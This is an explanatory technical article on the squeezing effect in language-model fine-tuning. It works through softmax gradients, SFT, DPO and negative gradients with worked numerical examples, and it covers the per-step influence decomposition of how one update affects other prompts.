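# The squeezing effect: how penalising unlikely responses concentrates a language model's probability on its likeliest tokens

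## How fine-tuning changes the probabilities of tokens

The squeezing effect is a side effect of training a language model to avoid certain outputs. An update that lowers the probability of an already unlikely token moves probability onto the model's most likely token and away from almost every other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method for fitting a model to human preferences, but running it for long enough can make even the responses that people preferred less likely. Ren and Sutherland (2025) named the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* and used it to explain this result. Their explanation depends on how a model turns scores into probabilities and how fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) changes those scores.

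### From logits to whole responses

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The distribution over the next token depends on the context, which is the prompt plus whatever part of the response already exists. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, describe the computation in two parts. A neural network turns the context into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and a matrix with one row per vocabulary token turns that list into one raw score for each token. These raw scores are the logits. They can be any real numbers, positive or negative, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

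$$\pi(i \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one.

In a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the third logit falls to −1 and the other two stay the same, the third token's probability drops to 0.035 and the others rise to 0.71 and 0.26, because the denominator they share has shrunk. No token can lose probability in a context unless some other token in the same context gains it. Here the two remaining tokens split the gain in proportion to the probabilities they already had. That proportional split depends on their logits staying fixed, but an actual training step changes those logits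 too.

The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, each taken in the context of the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.000027, so the model would produce it about once in 38,000 tries. Researchers therefore work with log-probabilities, which are added rather than multiplied. The natural log-probability of this response is about −10.5. Real values are much lower. In one of Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the preferred responses started with an average log-probability of around −130, which corresponds to a probability below $10^{-56}$.

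An unlikely response can consist entirely of likely tokens, and its total log-probability alone doesn't show whether it does. Suppose one response has 99 tokens at probability 0.9 and one at 0.0001. Its log-probability is about −19.6. A response of 100 tokens at 0.82 each has nearly the same log-probability, −19.8, but contains no unlikely token. The two would look almost identical on a plot of response likelihoods. The difference matters for a theory of what happens when training pushes an unlikely token down, because the softmax works on one context at a time.

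### Supervised fine-tuning and teacher forcing

The simplest kind of fine-tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer supplies prompts with responses, and training raises the log-probability of those responses. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{k} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The contexts $y_{<k}$ in this formula come from the supplied response, whatever the model itself would have written. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the supplied response is "The capital is Canberra". When training reaches the last word, the context contains "The capital is", even if the model left to itself would have opened with "Canberra" and stopped there. This practice has the name teacher forcing. It is convenient, because the network can process every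 position of the response in one pass, with a mask that hides the later tokens from the earlier predictions. But it also means that training adjusts token distributions in contexts that the model might hardly ever reach on its own.

SFT also lowers the probability of other tokens. The loss contains no term for any particular one of them, but probabilities must sum to one, so the supplied token's probability can rise only if others fall. In Ren and Sutherland's experiment, the average log-probability of the supplied responses rose during SFT, as expected, from about −130 to about −90. A gain of 40 multiplies the probability by more than $10^{17}$.

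### Direct preference optimization

Each example in preference data contains a prompt and two responses, the chosen response $y^+$, which a human or AI judge preferred, and the rejected response $y^-$. The older way to use this data, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to score responses in line with the judgments, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from a fixed copy of itself, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model after SFT. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, weighted by a parameter $\beta$.

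Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They started from the known solution of the penalised problem. For a reward $r(x,y)$, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over every possible response, which is out of the question. But one can turn the equation round and write the reward in terms of the model:

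$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The standard statistical model of preferences, due to Bradley and Terry, puts the probability that a judge prefers one response to another at $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference of the two rewards enters. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the two responses directly:

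$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

Training averages this over all pairs and uses teacher forcing on both responses. The margin $m$ measures how much further apart the two responses are under the model than under the reference model.

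This loss can fall even as the chosen response becomes less likely. At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so $m = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, and suppose that training lowers the log-probability of the rejected response by 30 and that of the chosen response by 10. Then $m = 0.1 \times (-10 + 30) = 2$ and the loss falls to 0.13, although the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less likely than before. Razin and colleagues point out that minimising the loss only requires the gap between the two log-probabilities to grow, which can happen while both responses become less likely.

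The gradient, which gives the direction of each training step, makes the two forces visible. For a single pair, the update to the parameters is proportional to

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[g^+ - g^-\big]$$

where $g^+$ is the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability with respect to the parameters, and $g^-$ is the same for the rejected response. The first term in the brackets pushes the chosen response up and the second pushes the rejected one down, with equal weight. The factor in front sets the strength of both pushes. In the worked case it starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.012 once the gap in log-probabilities has widened by 20. With $\beta$ at 0.5 it would start at 0.25 and fall to roughly 0.00002 at the same gap. A larger $\beta$ therefore makes the push stronger at first but nearly stops it sooner, which holds the model closer to the reference. The factor never reaches zero,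 so training that continues for many passes keeps pushing on pairs that the model already separates. Rafailov and colleagues reported that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate.

### Negative gradients, and where the responses come from

The second term in the brackets is a negative gradient, meaning an update that lowers the log-probability of a given token or response. It increases the cross-entropy loss on the rejected response, where SFT would decrease it. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classifies fine-tuning methods partly by whether they contain such a term. SFT on the chosen responses doesn't, but reinforcement learning methods such as REINFORCE and PPO do, as DPO does, because they usually compare each sampled response with an average and give a negative weight to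 responses that score below it. In the paper's experiments, methods with a negative gradient mostly did better than those without, especially when the reference model seldom produced the best responses.

They also sorted the methods by where the training responses came from. On-policy responses are sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy responses are written by people or other models. In the original DPO recipe, which is close to on-policy, developers sample two responses from the reference model, have people compare them, and train on the comparisons. In practice, developers like to reuse public preference datasets, whose responses often come from other models. When a dataset had no matching SFT model, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) recommended first running SFT on the chosen responses so that the reference model would resemble the source of the data.

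The distinction between on-policy and off-policy responses is a matter of degree, because a model changes as it trains and its earlier samples gradually become less representative of it. Usage also varies slightly, and Tajwar and colleagues use "on-policy sampling" only for methods that draw fresh responses during training, so they class ordinary DPO as offline even when both responses came from the reference model. The squeezing effect depends on how probable the rejected tokens are under the current model, and a model's own recent samples tend to contain tokens to which it assigns fairly high probability.

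### The missing probability

In 2024 several groups found that chosen responses often do not become more likely during DPO, even though the gradient raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, credited Pal and colleagues with the observation and reproduced it in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained to summarise Reddit posts. After an SFT stage, chosen and rejected responses both became less likely while the margin between them grew. Tajwar and colleagues got the same result with a smaller Pythia model on the AlpacaFarm dataset. When they used the larger Mistral 7B on another dataset, UltraFeedback, the chosen responses became more likely and only the rejected ones became less likely. They attributed the difference to UltraFeedback's more dissimilar pairs (for example, a GPT-4 response against a GPT-3.5 response)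 together with sufficient model capacity.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argued that some decline in the chosen responses' log-probability is to be expected. If we sample many responses from the reference model, the average change in their log-probability since the start of training equals minus the KL divergence between the reference model and the trained one. It is therefore zero at the start and negative as soon as the two models differ. If the developer made the reference model by SFT on the chosen responses, then those responses are roughly what it produces, and their log-probability has to fall on average. In a run without the SFT stage, the chosen responses stayed above their starting level, which fits this explanation. Tajwar and colleagues replied that the strict version of the argument needs the reference model to match the distribution of chosen responses exactly, which ordinary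 training pipelines don't achieve, and that the decline often appears anyway. The identity also gives only the sign of the average change and doesn't determine which responses become more likely.

Ren and Sutherland tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses in each pair, along with those of similar responses, including paraphrases written by ChatGPT that never appeared in training. None of the kinds of response they first tracked became more likely during DPO. This led them to ask "where has the probability mass gone?", because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one, so responses outside their sample had to be gaining what these lost.

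## What a negative gradient does to one token distribution

To find where the missing probability goes, Ren and Sutherland studied a single prediction in a single context. In this setting, a language model's last layer amounts to multi-class logistic regression, which scores each class, here each token, and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. They applied one negative gradient to one token and worked out how the probability of every other token changes. This setup leaves out the upward push on the chosen response and any effect on other contexts, but it still produces the squeezing effect.

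### How the logits move

Token $i$'s logit is $z_i = w_i \cdot h$, where $h$ is the context's hidden embedding and $w_i$ is the token's row of the output matrix. Ren and Sutherland treat $h$ as fixed and let the training step change only the output matrix. Fine-tuning normally also changes the layers that compute $h$, but this simplification makes the calculation short enough to do by hand.

Let $p_i$ be the probability of token $i$, and let $y$ be the token to penalise. The log-probability of $y$ is

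$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

An update can lower this number in two ways. It can reduce $z_y$, or it can raise the other logits, which makes the sum larger. The derivatives measure how much each logit matters:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_i} = -p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

A gradient step changes each logit in proportion to its derivative. A negative gradient on $y$ therefore gives

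$$z_y \leftarrow z_y - s\,(1 - p_y), \qquad z_i \leftarrow z_i + s\,p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

The step size $s$ is the learning rate times the squared length of $h$, times any weight that the loss puts on the response. The length is squared because each row moves by a multiple of $h$, and computing the new logit multiplies that change by $h$ again. In DPO the weight is $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, and in reinforcement learning it is the advantage, a response's score relative to the average. The penalty differs only in size between the two kinds of training. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) derives the same pair of derivatives for reinforcement learning, multiplied by the advantage.

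The other logits rise by a total of $s(1 - p_y)$, exactly the amount that $y$'s logit falls. Most of that increase goes to tokens that are already likely. If a token has probability 0.9, its logit rises by $0.9s$, but if it has probability one in a million, its logit rises by only a millionth of $s$.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, explains this with an unlikely token whose logit is −10 and a dominant one whose logit is 10. Lowering the −10 to −11 cuts the unlikely token's probability by a factor of about 2.7. Raising the 10 to 11 has almost the same effect, because the dominant token makes up nearly all of the softmax's denominator. Adding 1 to the logit of a third token with probability 0.01 would cut the unlikely token's probability by less than 2 per cent. A gradient step follows the direction in which the probability of the penalised token $y$ falls fastest, so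 when one token dominates, the step raises that token's logit almost as much as it lowers the logit of $y$.

The push on $y$ gets stronger as $y$ becomes less likely. At a probability of 0.5 its logit falls by $0.5s$, at 0.01 by $0.99s$, and at 0.00001 by $0.99999s$. SFT raises the supplied token's logit by the same amount, $s(1-p_y)$, but that push fades as training succeeds, and at a probability of 0.99 it is only $0.01s$. A negative gradient has no such stopping point, because $\log p_y$ has no lower bound. DPO does slow down through $\sigma(-m)$, but that factor depends on the margin between two whole responses, so it can still be large when a particular rejected token has almost no probability left.

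A penalty on the log-probability pushes a token with probability 0.00001 about as hard as one with probability 0.01, because taking the logarithm removes a factor of $p_y$ from the gradient. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) differentiates the probability itself, so its derivatives keep that factor. A penalty on the raw probability would therefore almost vanish for the token at 0.00001.

### Which tokens gain and which lose

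A token can become less likely even though its logit has risen, because the softmax compares it with all the others. The derivative of the softmax, which *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) obtains from the quotient rule, is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = p_i(\delta_{ij} - p_j)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. Adding up the effects of all the logit changes and dividing by $p_i$ gives the change in log-probability for a small step:

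$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j$$

So a token gains if its logit rises by more than the average, with each token counting towards the average in proportion to its probability. Under a negative gradient on $y$ the average rise is $s\left(\sum_j p_j^2 - p_y\right)$. A bystander's own logit rises by $s\,p_i$, and subtracting the average leaves

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx s\Big(p_i + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

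A token $i$ other than the penalised token $y$ gains probability only if $p_i + p_y$ is greater than the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. This condition follows from the softmax gradient, without any assumptions about language.

The sum of squares measures how concentrated the distribution is. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) calls it the collision probability, because it is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution produce the same token. It is $1/n$ for $n$ equally likely tokens and approaches 1 as one token's probability approaches 1. It is also the average probability of the tokens the model samples, since the model draws token $j$ with probability $p_j$. If the penalised token is at least as likely as this average, every bystander gains probability. If it is much less likely, a bystander gains only when its own probability is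 close to the sum of squares or above it, and in a concentrated distribution hardly any tokens are that likely.

For the penalised token the same calculation gives

$$\Delta \log p_y \approx -s\Big(1 - 2p_y + \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

which is always negative. Suppose one token holds nearly all the probability and $y$ is very unlikely. Then $\log p_y$ falls by about $2s$. The log-probability of an unlikely bystander falls by about $s$ in the same step, half as much as that of the token the update was aimed at.

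For larger steps, any bystander that the rule says will lose probability still loses it, but one that gains under a small step may lose under a large one. This is because the softmax uses exponentials of the logits, and the average of several exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average logit, so the threshold for gaining probability can only rise as the step grows. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the first is penalised, a small step makes both of the others more likely. A step with $s = 5$ raises the second to 0.93 but lowers the third to 0.05.

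### A worked example with four tokens

Suppose after the words "My favourite colour is" a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.90, "green" 0.06, "red" 0.03, "beige" 0.01 and every other token 0. The squared probabilities add up to 0.8146.

A negative gradient on "beige" with $s = 1$ raises the logit of "blue" by 0.90, that of "green" by 0.06 and that of "red" by 0.03, and lowers that of "beige" by 0.99. Multiplying each old probability by the exponential of its logit change gives 2.214, 0.064, 0.031 and 0.004. Dividing these by their total, 2.312, gives the new probabilities. The table shows them, along with the probabilities after penalising "green" or "blue" instead.

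| | blue | green | red | beige |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.900 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Penalty on "beige" | 0.957 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Penalty on "green" | 0.972 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Penalty on "blue" | 0.886 | 0.069 | 0.034 | 0.011 |

The penalty lowers the probability of "beige" by 0.008, from a starting value of 0.010, but "blue" gains 0.057. The rest of that gain comes from "green" and "red", which lose more than half their probability although the update did not target them. The rule predicts this, because at $p_y = 0.01$ an unpenalised token gains only if its probability is above 0.8046, and "blue" is the only token above that threshold.

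The increases in the other logits cause this loss. If the step lowered the logit of "beige" by 0.99 and left the others unchanged, the probability of "blue" would rise to 0.906, and those of "green" and "red" would rise very slightly too. In the actual step, the higher logit of "blue" enlarges the denominator so much that "green" and "red" lose probability despite the small increases in their logits.

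A penalty on "blue", the likeliest word, has a much milder effect. "Blue" loses 0.014 of probability and the three other words all gain. By the same rule, penalising the likeliest token in any distribution raises all the others, because the sum of squared probabilities can never exceed the largest probability. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* gives the length of the logit change as the step size times $\sqrt{1 - 2p_y + \sum_j p_j^2}$, which is 0.12 for a penalty on "blue" and 1.34 for a penalty on "beige". At the same learning rate, penalising "beige", which the model almost never says, therefore moves the logits eleven times as far as penalising "blue".

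If the four colours are equally likely, at 0.25 each, penalising "beige" squeezes none of the others. With $s = 1$, the penalty lowers "beige" to 0.109 and raises each of the others to 0.297. The squared probabilities sum to 0.25, and the probabilities of any two tokens sum to 0.5, so every bystander passes the test. The same holds for a uniform distribution over any number of tokens, since $2/n$ is greater than $1/n$.

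Repeating the step makes the squeeze worse. If we start again from the peaked distribution and penalise "beige" three times, each with $s = 1$, "blue" ends at 0.994, "green" at 0.004, "red" at 0.002 and "beige" at about 0.00003. "Green" is now 14 times less likely than at the start. Each step cuts "beige" by a factor of six or seven, and the steps don't get weaker, because the push on a token at 0.00003 is as strong as the push on one at 0.01.

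In this example, penalising "beige" once lowers the distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, from 0.41 to 0.21, while penalising "blue" once raises it from 0.41 to 0.46. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for reinforcement learning. It divides tokens into "peaks" and "valleys" according to their probability and finds that penalising a valley token lowers the entropy, while penalising a peak token tends to raise it.

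### Guarantees and trends

Ren and Sutherland list two guarantees and several trends. Their proofs compare each token's probability before and after the step. One step multiplies the probability of each bystander token by $e^{s p_i}$ and that of the penalised token by $e^{-s(1-p_y)}$, then divides the results by the probability-weighted average of these factors. A token gains probability if its factor is above the average and loses if it is below.

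The penalised token's factor is the only one below 1, so it is below the average, and $p_y$ must fall. Among the other tokens, the top token has the largest factor because its probability is the largest, so its factor is above the average and its probability must rise. Both results hold for every starting distribution and every step size. Ren and Sutherland also prove that if the distribution is uniform, all the tokens except the penalised one gain equally.

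According to the paper's main text, the lost probability is "largely" squeezed into the output that was most confident before the update. The proof shows only that this output becomes more likely, and the paper's result for the uniform case rules out a stronger general guarantee. With 50 equally likely classes, each of the other 49 receives one forty-ninth of what the penalised class loses, about 2 per cent. How much the top token gains depends on the distribution. In the colour example, the top token gains far more than "beige" loses when "beige" is penalised, but when "blue" is penalised and "green" is the top remaining token, "green" gains about two thirds of what "blue" loses.

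The most general trend among the other bystanders is that likely tokens tend to rise and unlikely ones to fall, which Ren and Sutherland describe as the rich getting richer. They argue for it informally, by counting how many factors are larger and how many are smaller than a token's own, and say that it might not be guaranteed. Part of the trend can be made exact. The factor $e^{s p_i}$ grows with $p_i$, so a likelier bystander always gains relative to a less likely one, and bystanders above some cut-off in the ranking gain probability while those below it lose probability. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves a related result, that when the penalised token is removed and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, a stronger penalty never increases their entropy.

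That holds even for a penalty on the most likely token. When "blue" is penalised in the colour example, the other three words all gain probability, but "green" rises from 60.0 to 60.8 per cent of their combined probability while "beige" falls from 10.0 to 9.6 per cent. Some concentration among the bystanders is therefore unavoidable. When "beige" is penalised, the damage comes from the bystanders' absolute losses, which depend on where the cut-off lies.

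In a flatter distribution, several tokens can be above the cut-off and gain probability. Suppose five tokens have probabilities 0.40, 0.35, 0.20, 0.04 and 0.01, and we penalise the last with $s = 1$. The two likeliest rise to 0.43 and 0.36, and the other three fall. The cut-off rises as the distribution becomes more concentrated, and by the third step the token that started at 0.35 is losing probability too. Repeated penalties therefore eventually leave only the top token gaining, even if the first step raises others too.

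Ren and Sutherland's next trend is that a peakier distribution squeezes more. When one token holds almost all the probability, they approximate the average factor by that token's own factor, and every other token's factor is below that. The gain-or-lose rule gives a threshold for the top token's probability, $m$. The remaining tokens share $1 - m$, so $p_i + p_y$ can't exceed $1 - m$ for any other bystander, while the sum of squares is at least $m^2$. Once $m$ is above about 0.62, $m^2$ is larger than $1 - m$, and a penalty of any size on any other token lowers every token except the top one. A model that puts two thirds of its probability on one next word already meets this condition.

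They also say that penalising a less likely token squeezes more, making the other outputs fall further and the top one rise further. For small steps, the claim about the other outputs is exact if only the target varies and the distribution stays the same, because $p_y$ is simply added in the formula for a bystander's change. The effect levels off quickly, though. Moving the penalty from a token at 0.9 to one at 0.01 lowers a bystander's log-probability by an extra $0.89s$, but moving it from 0.01 to 0.00001 lowers it by only about $0.01s$ more. A target has to be unlikely compared with the sum of squares, but making it even less likely adds almost nothing to a single step.

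The second half of the claim fails in the colour example. "Blue" ends at 0.972 after a penalty on "green" and at 0.957 after a penalty on "beige", so it gains more when the target is the likelier word, because "green" has more probability to lose. Tokens other than the target supply about 31 per cent of what "blue" gains when the target is "green", and about 85 per cent when it is "beige". Ren and Sutherland present the claim as a trend they saw in experiments, and one counterexample doesn't refute a trend, but this one suggests it would be better to say that the less likely the penalised token is, the larger the share of the top token's gain that comes from tokens that weren't penalised.

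Their last claim is that a larger learning rate or a longer feature vector amplifies everything, possibly by more than one would expect. Both enter through $s$, which is inside an exponential. So the same nominal learning rate can produce a small or a large step, depending on the length of $h$.

### The logistic-regression simulation

Ren and Sutherland checked these claims on a simulated classifier with 50 classes and five random features. They used a learning rate of 0.5 for positive updates and −0.5 for negative ones, and compared the predicted distribution before and after a single update. The baseline, an ordinary positive update, raised the probability of its target, class 21, and lowered the probability of every other class. The pattern held when they varied the number of classes, the features and the starting weights.

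They then tried negative gradients in three situations. They first penalised class 42 in a nearly flat distribution, where each class had a probability of around 0.02. Its probability fell sharply and the others gained about equally. Next they used weights that gave classes 5 to 11 fairly high probabilities and the rest very low ones, and penalised class 11, the most likely class. The lost probability went mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10, which were already likely, and the remaining classes hardly changed. They regard this second situation as a model of on-policy training.

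The third case used the same weights and learning rate but penalised class 42, whose probability was now only about 0.00001. Class 11 rose sharply, and every other class fell heavily, including 6, 9 and 10, which had risen when class 11 was penalised. This is the clearest example of the squeezing effect. Only the penalised class differs between the two runs, so the features, the step size and the shape of the distribution can't explain the contrast.

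With 1,000 classes the pattern was stronger. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the effective step may have been larger, since it depends on the length of the feature vector. They add that language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens, so squeezing should be noticeable in them even at small learning rates. The formulas only partly support this inference. The number of classes affects them only through the probabilities, and a vocabulary of 50,000 with the same concentration and the same $s$ would produce no more squeezing than one of 50. The better reason to expect squeezing in language models, which Ren and Sutherland also give, is that only a small part of the vocabulary is a reasonable next word in most contexts, so the distributions are usually far from flat.

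Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, reran all five cases with 50 and 1,000 classes and say they reproduced the original pattern. But when an unlikely class was penalised, Ren and Sutherland saw a big rise in the top class, while Mouiche and Bahi describe both extreme squeezing and an update that "effectively freezes", with a maximum change of about 0.000003. The two results could be consistent if the top class in the rerun already held almost all the probability, leaving very little to move. The rerun is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

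A distribution that looks unchanged on a plot of probabilities can still change a great deal on the log scale that researchers use to track responses. If a bystander token's probability falls from one in a million to one in three million, the drop is too small to see on the plot, but it lowers the log-probability of every response that uses that token in that context by 1.1.

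## How one update changes other prompts and responses

A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a training step that lowers one token's probability in one context also changes probabilities elsewhere. Ren and Sutherland describe these side effects with a formula they call the per-step influence decomposition. It multiplies three terms to approximate how a single gradient step on one example changes the model's log-probabilities on another.

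### The three terms

Let $x_u$ be the example in the training step and $x_o$ the example whose prediction we observe, and suppose for now that the model makes one prediction per input. A step with learning rate $\eta$ on a loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_u, y_u)$. The parameters affect the loss only through the logits on $x_u$, and they affect the observed prediction only through the logits on $x_o$. Applying the chain rule at both ends gives

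$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

The left side and $G$ are lists with one entry per token. $A$ and $K$ are square matrices with one row and one column per token.

$G$ is the prediction gap, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits on the trained example. For the cross-entropy loss it equals $p - e_y$, where $p$ is the current probabilities and $e_y$ is 1 for the supplied token and 0 for the rest. If three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second is supplied, $G$ is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Because of the minus sign in front of $\eta$, an ordinary step raises the second logit and lowers the other two. A negative gradient reverses all three changes.

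$K$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel, which describes how a change to the logits on $x_u$ affects those on $x_o$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of two gradients with respect to the parameters, that of logit $i$ on $x_o$ and that of logit $j$ on $x_u$. A step that raises logit $j$ on the trained example also raises logit $i$ on the observed one if the two gradients point in similar directions, and leaves it unchanged if they are at right angles. Ren and Sutherland use the matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, as a measure of how similar the two examples are to the model.

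$A$ converts logit changes on the observed example into changes in log-probability. Ren calls it a centring operator, and it equals $I - \mathbf{1}\pi^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $\pi$ holds the current probabilities on $x_o$. Multiplying by $A$ subtracts the probability-weighted average logit change from each token's own change. The same subtraction determined which bystander tokens gained and which lost in the single-context calculation. The written-out matrix is correct in the thesis, but its rows and columns are swapped in the 2025 paper's appendix.

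### From the same context to a different one

That earlier calculation is the case in which the observed and trained examples coincide. If only the output matrix changes, the gradient of logit $i$ is the hidden embedding $h$ in row $i$ and zero everywhere else, so

$$K(x_o, x_u) = (h_o \cdot h_u)\, I$$

When $x_o$ and $x_u$ are the same context, the dot product is the squared length of $h$ that appears in the step size $s$. A negative gradient reverses the sign, so the formula becomes $\Delta \log \pi \approx s\,A\,(p - e_y)$. Writing out its entries gives the earlier rule for bystanders.

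An update on one context changes the logits in another in the same pattern, in proportion to the dot product of the two contexts' embeddings. Suppose an update penalises "beige" after "My favourite colour is", where "blue" had probability 0.90. In a second context, "We painted the kitchen", the model gives "beige" 0.60 and "blue" 0.20. If the dot product of the two embeddings, $h_o \cdot h_u$, is half the squared length of the trained context's embedding $h_u$, every logit changes half as much in the second context as in the first.

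| | blue | green | red | beige |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit change | +0.450 | +0.030 | +0.015 | −0.495 |
| Kitchen, before | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| Kitchen, after | 0.355 | 0.117 | 0.115 | 0.414 |

"Blue" gains the most here too, although it was far from the most likely colour for the kitchen. The logit changes depend on the probabilities in the trained context, so the most likely token there gets the largest logit increase in any context with a positive overlap. "Green" and "red" gain a little, whereas the same update cut their probabilities by more than half in the trained context. The difference comes from $A$, which uses the probabilities in the observed context. "Beige" had a high probability there, so its falling logit pulled down the average logit change.

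Real fine-tuning usually changes the earlier layers as well, so the kernel is no longer a multiple of the identity matrix. A penalty on "beige" can then lower or raise the logit of "cream" in the second context, depending on how the two gradients align. The three-term formula still applies, but one can't work out the kernel by hand.

### Handwritten digits

Ren and Sutherland first illustrate the formula with LeNet, a small image classifier, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. They take one step on an image of a 4, using a large learning rate to make the changes visible, and look at three other images. The probability of the label "4" rises on another image of a 4. It also rises on an image of a 9, where that label is wrong. On an image that looks nothing like a 4, such as a 0, the prediction hardly changes. The gap term is the same in all three cases, so Ren and Sutherland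 attribute the differences to the kernel.

These small effects add up over many steps. Training on images of 4 keeps raising the probability of "4" on images of 9, and training on images of 9 does the same for "9" on images of 4, so both probabilities become inflated during training. Predictions averaged by digit show a similar pattern for 5 and 3 and for 8 and 5. The influence within a pair isn't exactly equal in both directions, because $A$ and $G$ depend on which image the classifier is trained on. Ren notes that the pattern fades as training approaches convergence. By then the classifier fits most of its training images, so their gap terms are close to zero and training on them has little effect on other images.

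### Responses of many tokens

If a language model wrote its own tokens during training, a change in the parameters would alter the later contexts as well as the predictions in them. Teacher forcing and the causal mask (the mask that hides later tokens) rule this out. Ren and Sutherland write $\chi$ for the prompt and the response together. The change in the distribution at position $m$ of an observed response is then a sum over all positions $l$ of the trained one:

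$$[\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid \chi_o)]_m \approx -\eta \sum_{l} [A(\chi_o)]_m\,[K(\chi_o, \chi_u)]_{m,l}\,[G(\chi_u)]_l$$

Each pair of positions has its own kernel matrix, which Ren makes explicit by giving $K$ both indices.

The observed response can answer the same prompt as the trained one. Suppose SFT trains the model on "The capital is Canberra", and we want to know what happens to "Canberra is the capital". "Canberra" comes fourth in the trained response but first in the observed one. Training raises its logit after "The capital is", and the kernel between the two contexts determines how much of that increase carries over to the start of the observed response. The other three trained words also contribute, each through its own kernel matrix. The change in the whole observed response is the sum of the changes for its actual token at each position. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*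 (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, writes the change in the response's overall score as a single inner product.

The sum is exact apart from the first-order approximation, but it has many terms. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses the formula only for the first token of the response, because the growing context complicates the analysis after that. The formula also relies on teacher forcing, so Ren and Sutherland say it doesn't directly cover reinforcement learning methods such as PPO, unless the implementation computes its probabilities that way.

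### Two pushes in direct preference optimization

DPO trains on two responses at once, so the formula has two kernels and two gaps. Leaving out the position indices, it is

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid \chi_o) \approx -\eta\, A(\chi_o)\left[K(\chi_o, \chi_u^+)\,G^+ - K(\chi_o, \chi_u^-)\,G^-\right]$$

$$G^{+} = \beta(1-a)\,(\pi(\cdot \mid \chi_u^{+}) - y^{+}), \qquad G^{-} = \beta(1-a)\,(\pi(\cdot \mid \chi_u^{-}) - y^{-})$$

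Here $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the target lists at each position of the chosen and rejected responses. The minus sign between the two products represents the negative gradient. Similarity to the chosen response pushes an observed response's probability up, and similarity to the rejected one pushes it down, even if the observed response never appears in training.

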